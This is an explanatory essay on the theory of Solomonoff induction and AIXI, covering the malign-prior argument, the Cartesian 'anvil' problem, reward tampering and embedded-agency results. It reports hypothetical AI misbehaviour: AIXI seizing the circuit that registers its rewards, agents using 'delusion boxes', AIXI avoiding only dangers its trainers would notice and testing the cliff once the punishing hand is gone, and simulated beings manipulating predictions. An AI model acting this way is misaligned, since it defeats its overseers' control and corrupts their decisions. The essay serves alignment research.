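Suppose aliens arrive with a box that they say can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. No program can do this. Every hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is a program, so none describes a box that is always right, and the aliens' claim has probability zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no number of correct answers can raise it above zero. A person who had watched the box get a million hard cases right would probably start to believe the aliens.

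One reader of Dai's list answered that Solomonoff induction could still use the box. A simple strategy is to predict that programs the box labels endless will never finish, give the others a small chance of finishing at each step, and keep a fallback in case the aliens are lying. A computer can follow this strategy, so the mixture already includes it.

The mixture would even predict the box's answers well. Suppose the aliens go through the first million programs in order. The number that finish can be written in about 20 bits, and a program containing that number can run all million in rotation until that many have finished. The rest never will. This would take unimaginably long, but the Solomonoff prior ignores running time. If the remaining instructions take 500 bits (a made-up figure), always guessing the more likely answer leads to at most 520 mistakes in a million. The mixture gives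 probability zero only to the claim that the box will be right *forever*.

The title of a 2023 LessWrong post begins "Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable". The dominance bound supports this claim for prediction, because it holds whatever produced the data. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, from November 2025, is more cautious and presents the method as an ideal for sequences generated by a computable process.

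Dai himself asked whether the method might be "good enough", since an AI that approximated it might do as well as any other agent people could build, even without what we would consider correct beliefs. That seems right for prediction, up to the usual constant, as long as the rival agents are also computable. It is less clear for someone who cares whether answers are true even if nobody will ever check them.

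### Why a richer language doesn't help

The obvious repair is to allow hypotheses that aren't programs. "The nth answer is yes if the nth program finishes" is a short, exact definition, even though no program can compute all the answers. One could give each definition in a formal language a weight based on its length. Dai considered a version based on second-order logic, which allows statements about all sets of things as well as about individual things.

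His objection uses the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If such a language had a formula T that applied to exactly its true sentences, one could construct a sentence S that amounts to "T does not apply to S". If S is true, T applies to it, which makes S false. If S is false, T doesn't apply to it, which makes S true. So no such formula can exist.

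If the aliens instead bring a box that decides whether any given sentence of the language is true, the enlarged method also gives their claim probability zero, because no definition in the language picks out the box's answers. A stronger language can define truth for the original language, but the aliens could then bring a box that decides truth for the stronger one.

A commenter working on the second-order version tried to show that zero is the right answer. If a box inside the universe could answer every question about the universe, someone could ask it whether it was about to answer "no", and it would have no correct reply. Dai replied that his box decides only the sentences of one particular logic, so there would be no paradox, though the universe would have to be richer than that logic.

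The commenter then suggested a box that second-order logic *can* describe, one that labels a sentence true if it holds in every set. Dai replied that this box and his own would give different answers for the sentence "the axioms of set theory do not all hold". If no single set is big enough to satisfy all the axioms, as Dai assumed, this sentence holds in every set but is false of the universe of sets as a whole. The commenter doubted the assumption and admitted that they did not know the subject well, but agreed that the proposal needed changing.

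They also asked whether it was fair to blame Solomonoff induction for this, since no language in any given collection can define truth for the whole collection. Dai agreed that the problem extended beyond Solomonoff induction. He wanted either a method that assigns nonzero probability to a truth-telling box for any formal language or a principled reason to assign such boxes zero, and said that nobody had either.

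Dai's argument relies on a contrast with people, who would give the aliens some small chance of telling the truth. But a person who is open to any such box hasn't written down a prior over all of them, and if they did, Tarski's theorem would apply to it too. The argument is good evidence that no formal prior captures everything people are willing to consider, but it doesn't show that people have a better method.

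### Berry's paradox and the search for a perfect prior

Dai adapted a version of Berry's paradox into an argument against every possible prior. The paradox comes from the phrase "the smallest positive integer that nobody can define in under twenty words." The phrase has only twelve words, so it seems to define a number that, by its own description, nobody can define in under twenty.

The probabilities that any prior P gives to an infinite list of objects add up to at most 1, so some objects must have a probability below 1/3^^^3. The first of these, x, has the short description "the first object to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3". If this description takes 500 bits, a prior that favors short descriptions should give x a probability of around 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵⁰, which is vastly more than P gives it. So P can't be the correct version of Occam's razor, and neither can any other prior,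 because each has its own x.

Readers objected that the description has to include P, so it isn't short if P is complicated. They also pointed out that if P is the Solomonoff prior, no program can use the description to find x, so it doesn't count as a description under Solomonoff induction. Dai accepted this second point but thought it *should* count under a correct razor. He said nobody can rule out some uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find x and show it to us.

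The x for 1/3^^^3 would be too long to write down in our universe, but with a threshold of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, x is a string of about 1,000 bits. If the aliens' device printed it, Solomonoff induction would lose about 1,000 bits, while someone who started with a 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ probability that the device would print x, and who could work out what x was, would lose only 500. But no computer can work that out. A device could also keep printing bits, using Putnam's construction against the Solomonoff mixture, which would then lose at least one bit at every step. Since the mixture contains a fair coin, its total loss can't exceed one bit per step by more than a constant, so its probabilities must approach 50%. A commenter said that it seems best to treat such a sequence as random, and it is hard to see what else a predictor could do.

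### The true prior, or one that works well enough

Dai also asked whether the universal prior is the "true" prior, which would make Solomonoff induction ideal reasoning itself, or only a good enough approximation of any rational agent. On the first view, someone who starts with different probabilities is making a mistake. On the second, rational agents can start with different priors, and the universal prior is useful because it never does much worse than any of them.

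Dominance supports only the second view, and only for agents whose priors a computer can at least approximate. The first view requires a reason to prefer one universal machine to the others. Dai listed the lack of such a reason as another open problem and asked whether it means that complexity is subjective. Tarski's theorem and Berry's paradox also count against a single true prior, since each applies to any candidate that someone can define.

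He also asked what conclusions the method actually leads to, for example about whether we live in a universe that runs on physics and has no creator. A commenter who had programmed physical laws professionally expected an exact Solomonoff inductor to remain permanently skeptical of relativity, because a grid of cells with an absolute standard of rest seemed much shorter to program than laws that look the same to every moving observer. Dai wondered whether this was true only of programs that run quickly on present-day computers. Another reader noted that a grid needs a smallest length, which nobody has observed. The first commenter conceded that nobody can rule out a very short program for relativity. So even people who accept the method can't find out what answer it gives.

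Another question was how a theory about strings of symbols applies to us, since our perceptions consist of "qualia", the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. One commenter called qualia irrelevant because any input can be written in bits. Another suggested that the brain might compute with continuous quantities, which bits would only approximate, but added that they had never needed more than 12 bits of precision in engineering. These replies show that bits could record the signals in a person's nerves, but not how a person would turn their experience into bits, which they would have to do to apply the method to their own perceptions.

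Dai still counts Solomonoff induction among his unsolved problems. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), his list of topics he had tried to make understandable to others, places it under problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas. That category also includes UDASSA, a theory that applies the universal prior to the question of which observer you should expect to be. When a commenter on the LessWrong version asked whether anybody outside MIRI's immediate circle had made progress on any of the listed problems, Dai answered that not a lot came to mind. By then he cared less about quick solutions than about making sure that people don't build or release very powerful AI without knowing that such problems exist.

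### Reasoners inside the programs

Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior is "malign" because, if someone used it to make an important decision, intelligent beings inside some of the programs might manipulate the prediction. Mark Xu (2020) set out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

1. The prior penalizes length but not running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe for as long as it takes.
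2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings with goals evolve and come to control much of their surroundings.
3. They discover that their physics is simple, which means that the program containing them has a fairly large weight. They also realize that people in other universes might use the prior to make decisions.
4. They work out where such a program would most likely read its output, such as one particular place at regular intervals. There they write the data that a decision-maker elsewhere would be observing. The program therefore predicts well and keeps its weight.
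5. When the decision comes, they write whatever will lead the decision-maker to do what they want.

Xu uses an invented programming language to illustrate how the shortest program can be an indirect one. Every character of a command in this language has to be typed ten times, so the shortest way to write almost anything is to type the one command that runs ordinary Python, then supply a Python program as text. Any safety feature of the new language would be lost. Similarly, the shortest program that produces our data might do so by simulating another universe with its own inhabitants.

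The dominance bound limits the total loss, but not when it occurs or how much depends on it, so it does not rule out this manipulation. Suppose the program for our own universe is 1,000 bits long, the one containing the manipulators is 970, and both fit all the data so far. The manipulators' program has about a billion (2³⁰) times as much weight, so it almost completely determines the next prediction. If that prediction is false, the program is eliminated and the mixture loses about 30 bits, well within the 1,000 that the bound allows, but any decision based on it will already have been made.

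### Counting the bits

This argument requires the manipulators' program to be about as short as the honest one. Xu estimates the length of the manipulators' program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. The rules take 6 bytes in one very compact language, and Xu allows 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading the output. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has found such a pattern.

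Xu compares this with the information someone would feed into the prior before an important decision, which he puts at a million bytes or more. He concludes that this leaves plenty of room for extra details that would make the beings interested in that decision. The comparison is misleading, because the honest program doesn't have to contain all million bytes either. It can derive much of the data from the laws of physics, and it needs extra bits only for what the laws leave open, such as chance events, which the manipulators can't predict any better.

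It is more useful to compare the parts of the two programs that differ. The honest program has to pick out one camera or keyboard from everything in our universe, while the manipulators can ignore every place where nobody is using the prior for something important. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a universal machine that suits them, and that one decision in 1,000 is important enough. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, which would multiply their program's weight by a billion to a trillion. But the saving is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the length of their universe, which Xu puts at anywhere from 80 to 8,000 bits.

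Dai avoided part of the uncertainty by assuming that our universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. Cole Wyeth (2025) quotes Dai's calculation in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. A program for our data specifies the laws, our universe's starting conditions and the location of our planet. A program for a simulated copy specifies the same laws, the simulators' starting conditions and the location of that copy. If the two programs are about equally long, each copy has about the same weight as the real planet, and a trillion copies run by one civilization would together greatly outweigh it.

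Adding copies can't increase the weight without limit, though. Within one universe, the weights of all possible directions add up to at most 1, so the copies together can gain at most the number of bits the honest program uses to locate our planet. Wyeth makes much the same comparison. He thinks it isn't clear whether the simulators' universe takes more bits to specify than our location in our own.

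### Whether the manipulators could succeed

A program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions seems longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu answers that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the beings it simulates decide to make it. This is a good answer because it distinguishes the case from a program that predicts stronger gravity tomorrow, which needs an explicit instruction on an ordinary machine.

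Another worry is that beings with different goals would cancel each other out. Xu replies that one very simple universe might have most of the influence over any given decision. And if 100 universes had equal influence, the beings in each could act with 1% probability, so they would rarely interfere with each other.

It is harder to explain how the beings would know where their output is read. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic points out that the rules for printing a program's output are separate from the rules of the universe inside it, and that the inhabitants can't observe them. With 80 output instructions and three options for each, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which intelligence doesn't reduce. Christiano replied in 2021 that the beings don't need to know. They only need to be easier to read than an ordinary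 camera, whose data sit in a magnetized patch of a disk moving through space. They could write the same message in many places at once, such as in star-sized clumps of matter. He admitted that the camera has some advantages, since it exists earlier in history, when less is going on. His reply weakens the objection, but neither he nor the critic calculated how many bits it would take to read a camera or a star-sized signal.

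The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raised a more basic difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computer program can't simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use a practical approximation. But a practical approximation has to favor programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates an entire universe before printing anything is extremely slow, so the beings can't influence the approximation. They can influence the exact prior, but they can't foresee how anyone will use it.

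A commenter replied that you can often predict a process without running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whose advice it will trust without building a copy of the government. The commenter added that theorists regularly study idealized cases and correct for the differences later. nostalgebraist answered that some idealizations get even the broad outcome wrong. If you treat air as having no viscosity, you miss the thin layer that forms around a wing, however small the real viscosity is. Neither side had a formal model that could settle whether the idealization in this case fails in the same way. Another commenter thought the hypothetical itself was flawed, because everything depends on how someone got access to an uncomputable prior, and the argument leaves that out.

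Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe has to be simple and has to produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late date may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants also need a great deal of computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes. He expects the threat to fade over time. The simulators would intervene at moments with short descriptions, and there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ descriptions of k bits or less, so such moments become rare. Each one that passes without intervention is evidence against the simulation. Dai's answer was that the simulators could keep starting new simulations from the point our world has reached.

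### Proposed remedies

The most common proposal is a speed prior, which also penalizes running time. In the version Xu describes, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the time, so a program that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps loses about 332 bits. That is far more than the 30 or 40 bits the manipulators save, but a full simulation of our universe would be heavily penalized too. The follow-up post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubts that a speed prior would work, because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about what aliens would do without simulating them. It adds that aliens could build real planets that resemble Earth, so looking for signs of a simulation wouldn't help either. Xu also considers choosing the universal machine according to precise details of history, so that it would take a lot of computation for anyone to work out in advance which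 prior we would use.

The manipulators may also not reveal any fault in the prior. David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the case for manipulation depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. Wyeth used to hold the related view that if the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then perhaps we should too, in which case nobody has attacked anything.

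Wyeth partly changed his mind in 2025. Anyone who predicts our world is part of it, but Solomonoff induction's prior doesn't take into account that the predictor is running on a computer somewhere. It therefore gives a low probability to the data coming from a robot's sensors rather than from, say, the inside of a star. Such data are less improbable in a universe whose inhabitants deliberately simulate decision-makers, which gives the simulation hypothesis an advantage it may not deserve. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign "in practice", and he isn't sure that the question matters outside theory.

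## The Cartesian objection: a reasoner that cannot locate itself in the world

Before Wyeth complained that the universal prior leaves out the predictor's own hardware, Bensinger had made a more general form of the objection in his LessWrong essays against the ideal. He argued that more computing power would not help, because the hypotheses in Solomonoff induction describe whatever produces the data, but none describes how the reasoner's own calculations happen inside that same world.

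Bensinger drew on Yudkowsky's arguments and mostly discussed AIXI, because an agent's mistakes are easier to see than a predictor's. He called the two machines in Hutter's model Alice (the agent) and Everett (everything else). Everett can affect Alice only through her input tape, and she can learn almost anything about what will appear there next. But a real computer's surroundings can also overheat its memory, edit its program or crush it. In a realistic model, Alice would be part of Everett, made of the same material and subject to the same laws.

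He called reasoners like Alice "Cartesian", after the 17th-century philosopher René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate but act on each other. People can easily imagine a pill that erases memories. Alice can predict what she would observe after taking one, but she has no hypothesis in which the pill alters the calculation that makes her predictions.

### Bridge hypotheses

A bridge hypothesis is a claim about which physical states correspond to the reasoner's own observations and computations. Examples are "I see red when this part of the camera chip has a high voltage" and "if the chip melts, I see nothing". According to Bensinger, AIXI has only a fixed rule that it observes a 1 exactly when the environment's program prints a 1. Evidence changes the weights of the programs but never that rule.

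The objection is slightly unfair to Solomonoff induction. A program that simulates physics also needs instructions for finding the observer and reading out the observations, and evidence can favor one set of instructions over another. The objection still holds in part, because those instructions specify only where the data come from, not which part of the world weighs the hypotheses and chooses the actions.

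Bensinger contrasted AIXI with TALE-SPIN, a 1976 program that made the opposite mistake. It told stories by working out how its characters would deal with problems. In one story, Henry Ant falls into a river, and his friend Bill Bird is there to rescue him. The story ends, "Gravity drowned." TALE-SPIN represented falling as gravity moving a character, so it put gravity in the river too, and gravity had no friends to rescue it and couldn't swim. Bensinger called this mistake naive monism, because it treats everything as the same kind of thing. A naive monist might try to work out the angular momentum of the number 000110. AIXI, by contrast, keeps its observations so separate from the physical world that it can't consider whether its own computation is a physical process.

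He wanted a reasoner that distinguishes the two but connects them through many possible bridges, each with its own prior probability. He illustrated the benefit with Cai, an imaginary robot made of tiles on a grid, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. If Cai has a hypothesis linking what it sees to the left-hand tile, it can work out that losing the tile would leave it acting on bad information, and it will then protect the tile even if nobody has trained it to.

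Bensinger calls the open problem of defining such a reasoner "naturalized induction." His rough proposal, for which he had no formula, was to favor worlds with simple laws and simple bridges, so that the reasoner looks for the simplest lawful world in which its data would be likely to arise. *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia points out that nobody has shown that such a prior would give better results. Bensinger accepts this but says it doesn't make AIXI any less flawed.

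### The anvil

Bensinger described three symptoms of AIXI's Cartesianism, the best known being that AIXI has no concept of its own death. Suppose someone builds AIXI using an impossibly powerful computer and rewards it for scientific discoveries. It drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. When deciding to do this, it compares the observations it might receive after the anvil lands but doesn't consider that there might be none. Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem.

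Bensinger argued that the obvious repair, including programs that halt, would fail because a halting program will always be less probable than a shorter one that keeps going. Suppose the shortest program that fits all of AIXI's observations, and would go on printing camera images forever, is 5,000 bits long. A version that halts when an anvil fills the camera's view needs an extra instruction of, say, 40 bits, which makes it about a trillion times less probable. Both versions fit everything AIXI has seen, so no past evidence can change the ratio. Only AIXI's destruction would favor the halting version, and AIXI could learn nothing after that.

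The conclusion is too strong. The standard formalism already includes programs that stop printing partway, because Solomonoff and Levin admitted them, so the dispute can only be about how much weight they get. A program can also stop printing without any instruction about death. For example, a program might simulate the robot's surroundings and find each new observation by searching for the next signal from the camera. After the anvil crushes the camera, the search never ends and the program prints nothing more. The rival program, which keeps printing images after the camera is crushed, is then the one that needs an extra instruction. Nobody knows which kind of program would be shortest for a real robot's data.

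Bensinger came close to considering this case. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff inductor would give a high probability to 2 and then zeros forever, so it can expect a sequence to run out. Bensinger replies that by the time AIXI reaches a cliff, it will have a complicated history of memories in which every run of zeros has eventually ended in a 1. He compares it to a person who keeps getting burned by a toaster in implausible ways and is asked how likely the universe is to end the next time they try to make toast. This reply works against a program that extrapolates patterns in the observations, but not against one that models the camera as an object that can break.

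The anvil also doesn't contradict the dominance bound. The bound adds up losses only on data that arrive, and none arrive after the anvil lands, so a predictor that expects to see angels incurs no loss. The error matters only when an agent uses the prediction to decide whether to drop the anvil. Guarantees about AIXI's actions don't cover this decision either because, as one LessWrong commenter noted, Hutter's proof of optimality assumes an environment in which no mistake is permanent.

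### Teaching AIXI to avoid danger

Xia proposes that a person could train AIXI by watching it and lowering its reward whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. Because AIXI is extremely good at generalizing, Xia argues, it should soon avoid dangers it has never met. Bensinger raises three difficulties with this proposal.

- AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, and would ignore any danger that it expected them to miss.
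- Small punishments near the edge don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, so AIXI might jump to find out. To prevent this, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could otherwise collect.
- AIXI would notice that punishments come from a hand near a button, and might test what happens at the cliff when the hand is gone.

Xia also suggests adding a third symbol, DEATH, to 0 and 1 and deleting every hypothesis in which any other symbol follows it. Bensinger replies that a program that prints a symbol AIXI has never seen is longer than one that doesn't, so this proposal has the same weakness as adding programs that halt. The same doubt applies to his reply, since it assumes that silence or DEATH always takes an extra instruction.

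Cyan, a statistician commenting on the dialogue, remarked that small children would also maim or kill themselves if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger agreed that a good design also needs suitable data. He added that if AIXI began with no conception of death but eventually formed one, his criticism would be "very wrong".

A commenter called itaibn0 described how this could happen. Suppose one AIXI agent runs on machines in several cities, and the machines share their data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, the agent stops receiving observations from that city and its actions there stop having any effect. The rule "a destroyed machine sends nothing" then covers every machine. A program in which the last machine keeps sending after its destruction needs an exception, which makes it longer, so program length now favors the hypothesis that the agent can die.

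A similar proposal was to let several AIXItls watch one another's destruction. One objection was that losing another machine doesn't end the observer's own input. In itaibn0's case, the agent does lose part of its own input. If it also loses the rewards that came from each destroyed machine, it has a reason to protect the last one. An AIXI researcher who commented anonymously on the essays saw no real distinction between an end to all observations and an endless blank observation with the worst possible reward. The two are equivalent for choosing actions, so AIXI can avoid dying without a special concept of death, but it needs experience of partial damage, which a machine facing its first anvil might not have.

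### Rewards and upgrades

Bensinger called the second symptom preference solipsism, meaning that AIXI has preferences only about its inputs. If it learns which circuit registers its rewards, it will take control of that circuit, much as Dai predicted in 2002.

AIXI's tampering with its rewards is a fault of its goal. It tampers because it correctly predicts that tampering will work, and a better predictor would only tamper more effectively. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau compared four agents based on AIXI but with different objectives, each with access to a "delusion box" that let it change its own inputs. The agents that sought reward, a fixed goal or accurate predictions all used the box constantly, but the one that sought knowledge did not.

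The commenter jimrandomh therefore suggested much the same remedy as Dai, which was to give the agent a goal about the world instead of about its inputs. Alex Mennen had already described a variant of AIXI that has such a goal and still uses Solomonoff induction. It is still difficult, as Dai had noted, to describe the states of arbitrary programs. Bensinger also wasn't sure that such an agent would recognize editing its camera's images as self-deception, since it might treat the edit as a way of changing the world.

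The third symptom is that AIXI has no reason to improve its own hardware. Its formula assumes that it will keep choosing the best action given everything it has observed. Xia suggests attaching a scanner that reports the state of AIXI's memory. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's reports but would still assume that damage to its memory could never affect its later decisions.

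The anonymous researcher thought AIXI could cope with much of this. Suppose that after step 718 a damaged robot moves its right arm whenever AIXI chooses to move its left. AIXI treats this as an environment in which that action has a different effect, and the mixture includes every computable environment of this kind. It also includes one in which the robot turns in circles whatever AIXI chooses. AIXI can therefore learn that certain events will ruin its control of the robot, and avoid them, without knowing that its own calculations depend on the robot.

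The exact AIXI can already compute everything its formula requires, so a faster processor would not help it. The third symptom, the one about upgrades, matters for AIXItl and other limited machines because they could benefit from better hardware. It is therefore weak evidence for Bensinger's main claim, which was about an ideal with unlimited computing power.

### What updating can and cannot teach

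Several readers thought AIXI would eventually learn through ordinary updating that it has a body. One of them argued that the Solomonoff mixture includes programs that simulate a robot in a room in great detail, down to the waste heat from its processor. If such a robot exists, these programs predict well and gain weight, so AIXI would learn about it.

The same reader later found a gap in this argument. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input. In the simulation, light can travel from the room to the robot's camera, and the signal can continue to its processor, but AIXI's formula supplies the robot's next action from outside, whatever the simulated processor would have done. If a laser cuts the simulated processor in half, the simulated arm still carries out the supplied actions. The reader conceded that this was the Cartesian boundary, but after looking more closely at an introduction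 to AIXI, they became unsure that the formula works this way. Hutter's definition supports the concession. AIXI can learn by updating that the machine exists, but a program that uses the supplied actions never models the machine's own computation as their source.

Other programs ignore the supplied actions. Christiano had argued by the end of 2011 that these programs would cause AIXI far more trouble than anvils would. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, he imagines a computer running an approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box, with one wire for input and one for output. He compares two programs that perfectly predict the computer's observations.

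- Model 1 simulates the universe but puts AIXI's chosen actions on the output wire.
- Model 2 simulates the universe, including the computer, and lets the simulated computer determine what goes on the wire.

Christiano supposes that Model 1 needs 10,000 extra bits to identify the output wire and give AIXI control of it. Model 2 then has almost all the weight. But in Model 2 AIXI's choices make no difference, so Model 2 gives it no reason to prefer one action over another. Its choice therefore depends on programs of intermediate length, such as one in which AIXI's actions have no effect unless it outputs a particular string of 19 bits, which earns it a large reward. AIXI would try the string, get nothing and move on to the next such program, so its behavior would look erratic to an observer.

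One commenter replied that for every program that rewards a given string, an equally simple one punishes it, so the two cancel out. For this reply to work, as with Pascal's mugging, they would have to cancel almost perfectly. A program 100 bits longer than Model 2 has about 10²⁹⁸⁰ times the weight of Model 1, so even a tiny imbalance would outweigh Model 1's entire influence on the decision.

Wyeth later replied more convincingly that Hutter's definition doesn't penalize a program for the information in the actions. Model 1 is given the actions as input, while Model 2 has to compute them. This matters a great deal for the exact AIXI, because no program can compute all its actions. Model 2 would sometimes be wrong about the output wire and would lose weight whenever the error affected later observations. After 10,000 bits of such losses, Model 1 would have as much weight as Model 2. Christiano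 begins his argument by pretending that a physical computer performs perfect Solomonoff induction, which is impossible in a universe that a program can simulate.

The objection is stronger for a real computer running an approximation, because a program for the laws of physics could reproduce the computer's output exactly. Christiano considered the reply that the computer might keep using Model 1 because it is too small to fully simulate itself and so can't confirm that Model 2 predicts its actions. He thought it very fragile to depend on an AI's failure to realize something, especially if the AI could observe its own hardware.

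### Two games that AIXItl loses

Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI, made a narrower argument in his 2014 LessWrong post "Failures of an embodied AIXI". He accepted that Solomonoff induction gives the best model one can get from its prior, though he doubted that the prior was the right one. He disputed the idea that building artificial general intelligence amounts to finding better approximations of AIXI.

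He used Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots can read one another's programs. A robot called Rob has cargo worth $1, and another called Omega has cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a simple program that is certain to drop Rob's cargo on the next turn. A short hand-written program wins the game, but AIXItl never does, however long it trains, because it controls only the register that holds Rob's next action and can't rewrite the others.

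Soares expected people to call this unfair because Omega reads Rob's code, so he offered a second game in which it doesn't. Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but working out how to exploit it takes so much computation that Rob's machine heats up. Omega defects if it feels any heat.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | 1 each |

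AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs before every move, so it heats up even if it intends to cooperate, and gets 1 point. A machine that could stop calculating for a while would get 2. The heat example is the more convincing one, because any physical computer gives off heat when it calculates, while few situations require a machine to hold a particular program in its first eight registers.

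Mennen objected that the hand-written program wins the first game because its author knew the rules, not because it isn't Cartesian. An agent that could rewrite itself before it had learned the rules of the game would probably break itself. Another commenter proposed treating each of AIXItl's outputs as a complete program for the robot, which the robot would run before restoring AIXItl from a backup. This could win the first game, but only because someone foresaw the need for it. AIXItl still wouldn't account for the possibility that it could die or lose the backup, and it would still heat up in the second game.

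Hutter's theorem assumes that an agent affects its environment only through its chosen actions, so it covers neither of these games nor Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge. Soares showed that AIXItl can lose to a much simpler program when that assumption fails. He still thought a physical AIXItl would be extraordinarily powerful, and he didn't show that it would usually do badly in the physical world.

### Dai's appeal to updateless decision theory

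Dai asked Bensinger whether he was spending a lot of time on a problem people had already solved. In 2009 Dai had proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a plan for responding to every possible input and judges that plan by its consequences everywhere the agent's decision procedure is running.

Dai's argument starts from the fact that mathematics has physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for a counterexample to it will ever find one. What a decision procedure outputs for a given input is also a mathematical fact, so it has consequences for any machine that runs the procedure. An agent can ask what would happen in each possible universe if its procedure gave a certain answer. It may be unsure whether some machine runs that procedure, just as it may be unsure whether some machine is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem.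 Dai concluded that an agent needs no special bridge hypotheses about itself.

One commenter explained that, under this approach, the agent would see that dropping the anvil leaves fewer things in the world that depend on its decisions, which makes its goals harder to achieve. A faster copy of itself would be useful because more things would then depend on its decisions. The approach would therefore address the first and third symptoms, and giving the agent a goal about the world instead of its inputs would address the second.

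Yudkowsky thought that Dai's suggestion might handle one part of the problem. It still needs a prior over universes, a way to recognize which processes in a universe are computing the same thing as the agent, and a way to continue when someone adds a new sensor. It also needs a method for handling logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that the agent hasn't worked out, and nobody had a complete one. Dai considered a problem solved if it could be reduced to another that an AI's designers have to solve anyway, but Yudkowsky disagreed. Dai's suggestion makes the reasoner's place in the world less of a special puzzle, but nobody could use it to calculate what an agent should do about an anvil.

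### Missing probability as death

Some of the claims about AIXI are precise enough to test mathematically. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the programs that stop printing. Because of these programs, AIXI's probabilities for its next observation and reward can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

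probability of death = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action), summed over every possible next observation and reward e,

where ν gives the probabilities according to some model of the environment. If the model gives 60% to one outcome, 30% to another and nothing to the rest, the probability of death is 10%.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which maximizes expected reward will treat this kind of death exactly like entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. Its attitude to death therefore depends on how its designers number the rewards. If it expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.4 each, life is worth 4 and death is worth 0, so it avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, life is worth −6 and death is still worth 0, so it seeks death. For an agent whose probabilities always add up to 1, the same subtraction would change nothing. The proofs cover only an agent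 that already knows its environment, and only actions that lead to certain and immediate death. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but warn that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

This disproves the claim that AIXI can't represent its own death, at least if death means that observations stop. But other results in the paper partly support Bensinger. For any risky environment, there is a safe one that gives the same relative probabilities to everything the agent might observe but never kills it. Each time AIXI survives a risk, the safe environment gains weight relative to the risky one. After 20 steps that each carried a 10% chance of death, its relative weight has grown by a factor of about 8. No observation can reverse this, because the only evidence for the risky environment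 would be AIXI's death. If the true environment is computable and AIXI uses the standard weights, its estimate of the risk at each step tends to zero as long as it survives, however high the true risk is.

This overconfidence doesn't necessarily extend to actions that AIXI has never tried. If it always stays away from a cliff, the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the hypothesis that jumping is harmless predict the same observations. Their relative weights never change, so AIXI can go on believing that a jump might kill it. The danger is greatest for an agent that has taken many risks and survived them.

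How AIXI would treat its first anvil depends on how much weight it gives to programs that stop producing output when the anvil lands. Nobody has calculated this, and the theorems don't settle it. The theorems also don't cover an accident that damages the machine's memory or reasoning without ending its observations.

In the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions an argument that one could deal with the anvil in practice by carefully redefining how AIXI behaves off-policy, meaning after a history its own choices would not have produced. Wyeth has argued that people could teach such a version to avoid anvils, though this, like Xia's rewards, depends on a teacher.

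### A version of AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its own hypotheses is to treat its actions as part of the data. Bensinger's critics and supporters had argued informally about such changes, but in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found no detailed analysis of this one, although people usually assumed it would fail. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the original AIXI is a Cartesian dualist, and compare it to someone playing a video game who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game.

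In their variant, joint AIXI, a single Solomonoff mixture predicts the whole sequence of actions and observations, so AIXI's own choices become evidence. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and AIXI takes an action to which one assigned 90% probability and the other 10%. In the ordinary version the weights stay equal, because the hypotheses don't predict actions. In joint AIXI they become 9 to 1, which changes what AIXI expects to observe next.

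Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn an extremely simple environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero. The probability that the ordinary AIXI mixture assigns to them never falls below a fixed positive level, because that mixture includes a short program that copies the action. The joint mixture includes similar programs, but they also have to predict the actions, and they lose weight when they predict them badly.

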